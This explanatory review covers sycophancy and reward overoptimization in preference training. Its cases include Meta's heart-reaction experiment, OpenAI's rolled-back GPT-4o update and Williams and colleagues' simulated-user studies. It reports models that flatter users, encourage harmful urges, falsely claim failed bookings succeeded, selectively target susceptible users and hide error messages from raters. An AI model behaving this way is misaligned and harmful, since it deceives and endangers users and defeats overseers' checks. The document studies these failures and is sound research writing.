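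Blank and colleagues checked OLMo 3's AI-written preference data for the rater bias that this explanation requires. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. The data therefore favoured correction, yet training on it still made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. The covariance rule can still hold, because it concerns the reward that training produces on the test questions. But a company can't rule out a harmful reward just because it finds no preference for agreement in its data.

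Changes in confidence make it harder to compare models before and after training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 models at different stages, points out that how often a model changes its answer depends on both how far the user's claim moves it and how confident it was in its original answer. Later training affects this confidence far more than it affects the influence of the user's claim. A model may therefore change its answer more often only because it has become less confident, even if no reward favoured agreement.

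### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

In the first example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns the share of endorsements to 30%. In the example with a few superb corrections, $\lambda$ is zero at $\beta = 1$, because training already reduces endorsement. Of all the policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model did, this adjustment gives the one closest to the policy ordinary training produces. It doesn't change how the corrections rank against each other, so training can still make them clearer or kinder. It only prevents an increase in endorsement, so the original 30% remains.

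Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper proposes a single value that keeps average sycophancy unchanged. Endorsement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Applying the penalty requires two pieces of information. The first is whether an answer endorses the user's belief, which is hard to judge when the answer is vague or leaves out inconvenient facts. If a detector misses some endorsements, training teaches the assistant to agree in ways that escape the penalty. Suppose the detector misses one endorsement in five in the first example, with $\beta = 4$ and a penalty of 0.5. The share of endorsements then rises from 30% to 49%, and the detector misses about two-thirds of them.

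The method also requires knowing that the belief is false, so that warranted agreement isn't penalised. But a company that could recognise every false belief could reward accuracy directly. The method is therefore most practical for questions with known answers, and helps little with something like a family quarrel. Shapira and colleagues prove the method's properties but don't test it. They do cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

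### Sycophancy as a way to escape checking

A company might also have a reason to make its assistant agreeable even if nobody rewards agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) build an economic model of a user who doesn't know whether an assistant is as reliable on her topic as the company advertises. The company wants her to believe it is. Before she asks anything, the company chooses how the assistant will turn its best estimate into an answer, and she knows this policy. An answer counts as sycophantic if it is closer to what she expected than the assistant's estimate is.

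Suppose a user expects a tax refund of \$1,000, and the assistant's evidence points to \$2,000. An honest assistant weights its evidence by how reliable the evidence is. If that weight is 30%, the best estimate is \$1,300. An assistant as reliable as advertised might give its evidence a weight of 97% and answer \$1,970. An answer far from the user's expectation is therefore a sign of reliability, so a weak assistant can look better by exaggerating. If the user never checks, the company's best policy in this example is to multiply every departure from her expectation by 1.8, which turns \$1,300 into about \$1,540. The factor falls to 1.19 if she checks a quarter of all answers at random, and it is still 1.06 if she checks every answer.

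The result changes if the user checks surprising answers more often. A check reveals the truth, and a weak assistant's answers tend to be farther from it, so each check slightly damages the company's reputation even when the assistant is honest. The user checks answers less often when they are close to what she expects, which gives the company a reason to move answers toward her expectation. Cheng and Reshidi work through a case where the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to 25% for a very surprising one. In that case, the company's best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the assistant's estimates and exaggerates the rest.

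Sycophancy gets worse the more accurate the assistant is advertised to be, because a visible error does more damage and an unchecked answer is worth more. It fades when the assistant is about as good as advertised. It also fades when the assistant knows almost nothing about the topic, because its honest estimates would all be close to the user's expectation and reveal how little it knows.

The argument is purely theoretical. It assumes that the company knows how reliable its assistant is on each topic, that the user understands its reporting policy, and that a check reveals the exact truth. Cheng and Reshidi present no evidence that any company trains this way, but they do show that removing rewards for agreement might not remove every incentive for sycophancy.

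### What would tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict little sycophancy where a model is accurate and confident, so good behaviour on easy questions can't separate them. They differ elsewhere.

| Situation | If raters' bias is the cause | If surprise-based checking is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raters stop favouring endorsement | Training stops increasing sycophancy | The incentive remains |
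| Users check all answers equally often | No change unless their ratings change | Answers become exaggerated |
| The assistant knows very little about the topic | Large increases are possible, because it is unsure | Most answers are exaggerated |
| Nobody can check the answer | Sycophancy can still grow | No sycophancy from this source |

The most direct test would be to train two assistants, each on feedback from one of two similar groups of users. The first group would check a random sample of answers, and the second would check the answers that surprised them. If the first assistant became bolder than its evidence justified and the second became more agreeable, that would support Cheng and Reshidi's explanation. If both became equally agreeable, raters' bias would be the better explanation.

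Existing evidence favours the raters' account for at least some behaviour. Shapira and colleagues produced more sycophancy just by selecting answers with a reward model, with no user present to check them. Assistants also take the user's side in personal conflicts, where the user usually can't verify the verdict. Cheng and Reshidi cite studies that found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on factual questions, and more on international law than on elementary mathematics. Either account could explain the difference between law and mathematics, since models are probably less sure about law. But the raters' account better explains why sycophancy is more common on matters of opinion, which have no correct answer to check against.

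The two causes could also work together. A rater who wants accuracy but checks only surprising answers will catch mistakes in corrections but miss them in endorsements. The resulting comparisons would favour endorsement even though the rater doesn't prefer flattery, and training would enlarge that bias like any other.

### When a proxy stops tracking its target

Sycophancy is one case of a more general problem. A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and a proxy pushed hard enough tends to stop tracking its target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this carefully. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a policy against those, and checked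 the results against the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. The drift penalty did not: in these experiments it worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

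Gao and colleagues also showed why random error alone can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger optimisation still improves the true reward, although part of the proxy's gain is noise. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows larger among the unusual answers that training favours.

Later work found the same pattern well beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, produces a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect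 proxy can also lead to steady improvement or immediate decline, depending on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. For example, a reward model does harm if it overrates only flattery, but not if it overrates every answer by the same amount.

The newest scaling law adds the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

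$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may drift. Extra drift stops helping once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, and the returns to more data diminish quickly. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The pattern held even when they added enough random error to reverse a third of the labels.

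These laws describe how well a policy scores on the gold model, which in practice would stand for the raters. They don't show whether satisfying the raters serves the user. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model without random errors, yet sycophancy can still grow under those conditions.

Limiting drift doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained against a flawed reward. Its accuracy on a small test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% by step 45 of 476, although its divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

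A collapse like that is easy to notice. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with learned rewards, describes a less visible failure, in which overall success rises while one kind of mistake becomes more common. Sycophancy could grow in the same way. An assistant that becomes better at most tasks and slightly more flattering will improve on any measure of average quality, so a company has to test for flattery separately to detect it.

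## User reactions in live products: Meta AI and the GPT-4o update

Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained a live assistant on its users' ratings. Meta raised the weight of heart reactions in steps and kept the rest of the training fixed, so its account is better evidence of cause and effect than OpenAI's. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training together with several other changes, released the model to ChatGPT's users, and withdrew it within days. Its account explains more than Meta's about how a company can receive a warning and launch anyway.

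### Training on hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether a new user stayed. They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but it couldn't separate the effect of good answers from the enthusiasm of people who already liked the product when they arrived.

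The link between hearts and users staying is also weak for changes of a realistic size. If the share means hearts per answer, a difference of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of 0.1%. The largest increase Meta later achieved was 0.028 percentage points, which would correspond to about 0.02% higher odds of a user staying.

Because hearts are so rare, a classifier that always predicted no heart would be right 99.9% of the time. The team therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% of the answers had hearts. At the natural rate, those 100,000 hearts would come from about 100 million answers. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and whether the user left a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the trained classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

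The team then checked whether the classifier could predict the results of live tests. The classifier scored how ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to get heart reactions, answered the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. But the scores can still be a poor predictor for a model trained to raise them.

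For that training, Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and combined the heart classifier with their reward models for helpfulness and safety. The classifier and the two reward models each had their own set of prompts. The policy learned from best-of-N sampling with N = 4, under a drift penalty. The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

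| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

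Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. The 28% gain is an increase from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval is 0.7% to about 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and the moderate gain could be chance. The classifier's average scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live hearts did but within the margin of error, so the classifier still predicted hearts fairly well at these weights.

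### What the extra hearts cost

The paper gives the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only the gaps between reward scores are meaningful. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.07 means annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a moderate one about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means they would prefer it to an aggressive one about 56% of the time. The aggressive version received 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers but lost a noticeable amount of what annotators valued.

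Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions. Han and colleagues write that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous given these figures. Violations rose partly because the classifier gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely leave a heart on an answer that turns them down. The team tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, and they relied on the safety reward to offset this bias.

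Most of the visible change was in tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length stayed within 2% of the baseline, so raters' preference for long answers doesn't explain the gain. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it rewarded accuracy only weakly. In one example, where a user said their day was going badly, the classifier scored a reply that ended with encouragement and a list of resources higher than one that ended by asking what was wrong.

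The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because farewells attract hearts. It answered each of one user's gibberish messages with a new farewell. The paper lists the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking, but one of that version's high-scoring replies greeted a user, said how nice the chat had been and wished them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

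The experiment shows that training on approval can reinforce behavior that merely accompanies approval, such as premature goodbyes, even if nobody prefers it. It isn't direct evidence that hearts cause sycophancy, because it did not measure whether the heart-trained versions agreed more often with false claims.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights, and judged the moderate one a healthy balance. They suggest that future work reward hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score. In a weighted sum, enough extra charm can make up for lost helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, although a passing answer could still be needlessly flattering.

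### What changed in GPT-4o

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness several times over the following year. OpenAI says the April 2025 update combined candidate changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory (the facts ChatGPT stores about a user) and fresher data. The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

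OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It has also seen cases where facts stored in memory made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. The company doesn't claim that thumbs ratings alone caused the problem, and it reports no results for a version trained without them.

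Changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. With any single change, the candid answer is still 0.6 ahead, so training still favours it. With all three, the flattering answer is 0.2 ahead, so training favours flattery.

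Other accounts put more of the blame on ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams identified a single cause, too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked. This claim is stronger than the one OpenAI published. It could reflect what staff found after the first assessment, or it could be a simpler version of the same finding.

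OpenAI had trained on its users' reactions before April. In its first statement, it wrote that it already used thumbs ratings to teach models how to apply its principles. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to an internal shift from professional evaluations toward user feedback. The longer text of the article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices.

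According to the same article, early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on these choices improved little on tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LMArena. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily use as a "wow" bump. Engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The April update therefore added thumbs ratings to a model that OpenAI had already tuned to its users' preferences.

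### Why the tests did not stop it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, its standard tests before launch, which covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about topics such as suicide and health. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against it. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of that process.

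The A/B tests showed that users liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had built many versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one of these finalists, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing HH for these reasons added another round of selection for user approval.

Experienced staff also tried the update by hand, in what OpenAI calls a vibe check. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that members of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts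 could both be accurate if the concern never became part of the formal test report, but in that case the process lost its most useful finding.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores and happy users because a few experts disliked its manner. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The experts had given only a qualitative judgement, and the A/B test did not measure sycophancy.

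### Release and rollback

The GPT-4o update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects worse examples. In one reported case, a user wrote of stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

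Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster than replacing the model, but it doesn't remove habits learned in training.

The complaints do not prove that most users disliked HH. People who post screenshots are a self-selected group, like people who press thumbs-up, and some of them were trying to provoke a ridiculous answer. Most users may well have enjoyed the model, as the A/B test suggested. But conversations with someone who has stopped taking medication are a tiny share of the total, so the test could have measured approval correctly and still revealed almost nothing about how the model handled them.

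Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, which was itself one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is a practical problem with fixing flattery after release, because the update that introduced it usually also contains improvements the company wants to keep.

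The Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died. HH was available for less than a week before GG returned, so that update alone is unlikely to account for a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. Individual cases also can't show how many crises would have happened without ChatGPT, and OpenAI, among others, says that the causal role of AI is still unclear. The reporting does establish that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no measure of this kind of harm to compare with its approval figures.

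### Two signals and two habits

Meta's aggressive version ended conversations too early, while OpenAI's HH prolonged them. HH had won a test that tracked whether users returned each day. Measuring whether conversations continued might have revealed the early farewells from Meta's version, but it would probably have made HH look even better.

At both companies, people who read the answers noticed problems that the ratings had not revealed. Meta's researchers found the unwanted goodbyes by examining conversations, and OpenAI's testers sensed the excessive validation before launch. Meta's problem was easier to act on because its researchers could count uses of "bye" and show that the rate had quadrupled. Sycophancy has no single telltale word, so to measure it OpenAI would have needed a set of prompts, prepared in advance, on which agreeing was wrong.

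The sizes of the effects are harder to compare. Meta reported the exact weight on hearts and varied only that weight across its three versions. OpenAI has not disclosed the weight on thumbs ratings, and its update changed several things at once. Meta's results make it plausible that thumbs ratings pushed GPT-4o toward warmth and validation, but they can't establish how much of the April shift came from those ratings, from memory or from the other changes.

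### Criticism and promised changes

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Some AI experts told the Times they were astonished that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, particularly since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law points to a commercial motive, because companies profit from products that people enjoy and flattery can make an assistant more enjoyable.

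These criticisms call for different remedies. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem with HH, but it won't catch failures nobody has thought to test for. Expert testers can notice unexpected faults, but their judgement is less consistent and may reflect the tastes of a small group. A rule letting them delay a launch until someone explains their concern would use their judgement without treating it as final. A delay would have done OpenAI little harm, since the earlier version still worked.

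The company promised several changes in its two statements. It would:

- treat hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
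- revise how it collects and uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily;
- explain updates and their known limitations, including updates it considers small;
- offer several default personalities and more ways for users to adjust the assistant.

Neither statement included a promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. OpenAI still considered them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to the Journal article, OpenAI later adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. This is reasonable if the problem was the balance of rewards. But the right weight for user feedback depends on the other rewards, so a weight that is safe in one update may not be safe in the next.

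### What the companies did next

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was the first large test of these promises. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian trade article from October 2026, reports OpenAI's own measurements. In its sycophancy tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. It is encouraging that sycophancy also fell in real use, because a model can learn to do well only on familiar test prompts. But the baseline was GPT-4o, the model that had caused the problem, and OpenAI chose what to count as sycophantic.

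Many users found GPT-5 colder and missed GPT-4o's manner. Some said they had lost a friend, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users therefore liked GPT-5 less even though its answers were better in one important way. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides being less flattering, so these reactions don't show how much approval OpenAI lost by reducing flattery.

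By October 2025, OpenAI was under commercial pressure again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A user who picks "friendly" has asked for warmth, but the company still has to make sure that the assistant corrects false claims.

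In a December 2025 memo, seven months after the rollback, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave topping LMArena's leaderboard as an example of what this should achieve. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

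A small group was still loyal to GPT-4o when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) put the model's daily users at 0.1% of ChatGPT's total, or about 100,000 people, and reported protests over the colder personality of GPT-5.2, then the newest model. A group this small could barely change an average rating in an A/B test, whether the model was helping or harming them.

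OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. Since the old rule against sycophancy did not stop the April 2025 launch, the tests and the authority to act on them matter more than the wording. GPT-5's results show that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but not that a bad result would stop a launch. That would be clear only if the company delayed or cancelled a model for being too flattering even though users liked it. The Journal article reports that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release, although it doesn't say that sycophancy was among their concerns.

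Meta has become more cautious in at least one product. The team behind its AI characters keeps user signals out of the reinforcement learning reward. Those characters are for companionship and entertainment, so the policy doesn't show whether Meta still trains its general assistant on heart reactions.

Anthropic has studied the thumbs ratings that Claude's users give, but it could do that without rewarding a model for them. The company also ran an early test for sycophancy, but this doesn't show how much a user's thumbs-up counts in Claude's training or whether a poor test result can hold back a release.

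## From flattery to deception: models that learn to win ratings from susceptible users

Users of GPT-4o's April 2025 update could see its flattery and complained about it. An assistant trained on ratings might also learn to please people in ways they can't see. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight and the booking system fails. The user may tap thumbs-down if the assistant admits this, but will probably be pleased if it says the flight is booked, at least until they find out that it isn't.

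The false report is deception rather than sycophancy. Following earlier work on AI, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines *deception* as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition, but most versions depend on whether the system gains from the influence and acts with intent, whether the person is unaware of what it is doing, and whether harm follows. Unawareness is the main difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people can usually tell when someone is trying to persuade them and can resist.

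The flight request could lead to sycophancy, deception or manipulation. An assistant that praises a reckless travel plan is sycophantic, and one that invents a booking is deceptive. If it emphasizes the bad weather so that the user drops the request and never learns of the failure, it is manipulative. The same remark would be ordinary advice if the assistant made it because of a storm.

A thumbs-up can reward any of these because it records that the user was pleased but not the reason. Training can therefore reinforce deception even if the model does not plan to deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an incentive, which exists whenever a behaviour raises the reward, from intent, which requires something like reasoning about the behaviour's effect.

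### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations. Llama also simulated the users in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth. The simulated users rated answers from 1 to 10. The team labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on these labels with KTO. They collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

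| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence | To encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | To report success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To play down the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
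| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model described this as a temporary loan and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock.

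Booking is the clearest case of deception, because the user sees the chat but not the failed tool call. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned not to mention it. Sometimes it said the booking had gone through. Other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it had not tried to book yet. A user doesn't have to be gullible to be deceived, since nothing in the chat reveals the failure.

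### Finding the susceptible few

In therapy talk, by contrast, many real users would probably prefer a hard truth to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Most users' profiles described them as independent, and the other profiles suggested users who were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Only the second group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

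Some invented ratings show why. Suppose most users give sound advice an 8 and harmful encouragement a 2, while susceptible users give sound advice a 3 and encouragement a 9. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 8.02 |

Targeting susceptible users raises the average rating by 0.12, so the harmful version would look very slightly better than the safe one in an A/B test. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected rating only when a user is more likely than not to be susceptible, so the model needs some clue about which users are.

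A model can learn to target susceptible users without a label such as "gullible". Williams and colleagues ran follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one, they removed the profiles and left only hints in the opening message. When the hints were faint, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but could do so after two. In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. In a third, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the gullible profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

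Training on user ratings is more likely than training on paid annotation to teach a model to target susceptible people. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user who rates an answer also wrote the messages that prompted it, and those messages can contain clues that the user is susceptible.

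Standard tests also missed the change. The team ran two sycophancy tests and one for toxic language, and training often made little difference to the scores, even when every simulated user was susceptible. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions, and the other asks for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics. Neither includes a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

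### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed general safety data into every round of training. In therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up to 75% of the total. The added data did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that used rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

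In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed tool call and was instructed to treat hiding an error as deception. The model stopped claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. A more direct check would use a program to compare the assistant's report with the tool's log and verify whether a reservation exists. That would catch the false report, but deciding whether a warning about the weather was needless would still require judgement.

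Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. The researchers caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What simulated users can establish

The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce selective harm, but not how often it would in a real product. Some of the simulation was deliberately unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risky action had a good experience and rated later answers more highly. The simulated users also rated every answer, whereas real users rarely rate any. If susceptible users are rare and most of them never rate anything, real data would contain far fewer of their ratings for the model to learn from. Companies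 also combine user ratings with other rewards that might outweigh them.

Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024. The team found the same harmful behaviours in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the behaviours weren't unique to Llama. A larger model may be better at spotting vulnerable users, but it may also have stronger safety training, and we can't tell from the experiment which matters more.

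The assumption that some people reward harmful answers is easier to defend, because Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs had above-average thumbs-up rates. The booking case requires only that users can't see what the assistant did, not that they have any special weakness.

### When raters cannot see what happened

Lang and colleagues worked out the theory of that case. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything relevant to their judgement. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction to the command that discards error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

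Suppose the installation works half the time. The user gains 6 points from a success, loses 4 from a visible failure, and loses 5 from a hidden failure because it is harder to repair. Not trying scores 0. An assistant that shows its errors gives the user an average of $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 4 = 1$ point, and one that hides them gives $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$.

But a rater who finds no message in the log doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they value the empty log at $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$. The assistant that hides its errors then appears to be worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$ points, so training favours it over the honest one. With these numbers, training favours hiding unless the rater puts that chance at 80% or higher.

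Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If an installation normally succeeds silently, a suspicious rater may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and the first problem *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when raters' limited view leads training to produce a policy that isn't the best one, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who judge sensibly given what they see, so neither more data nor more careful raters would solve the problem.

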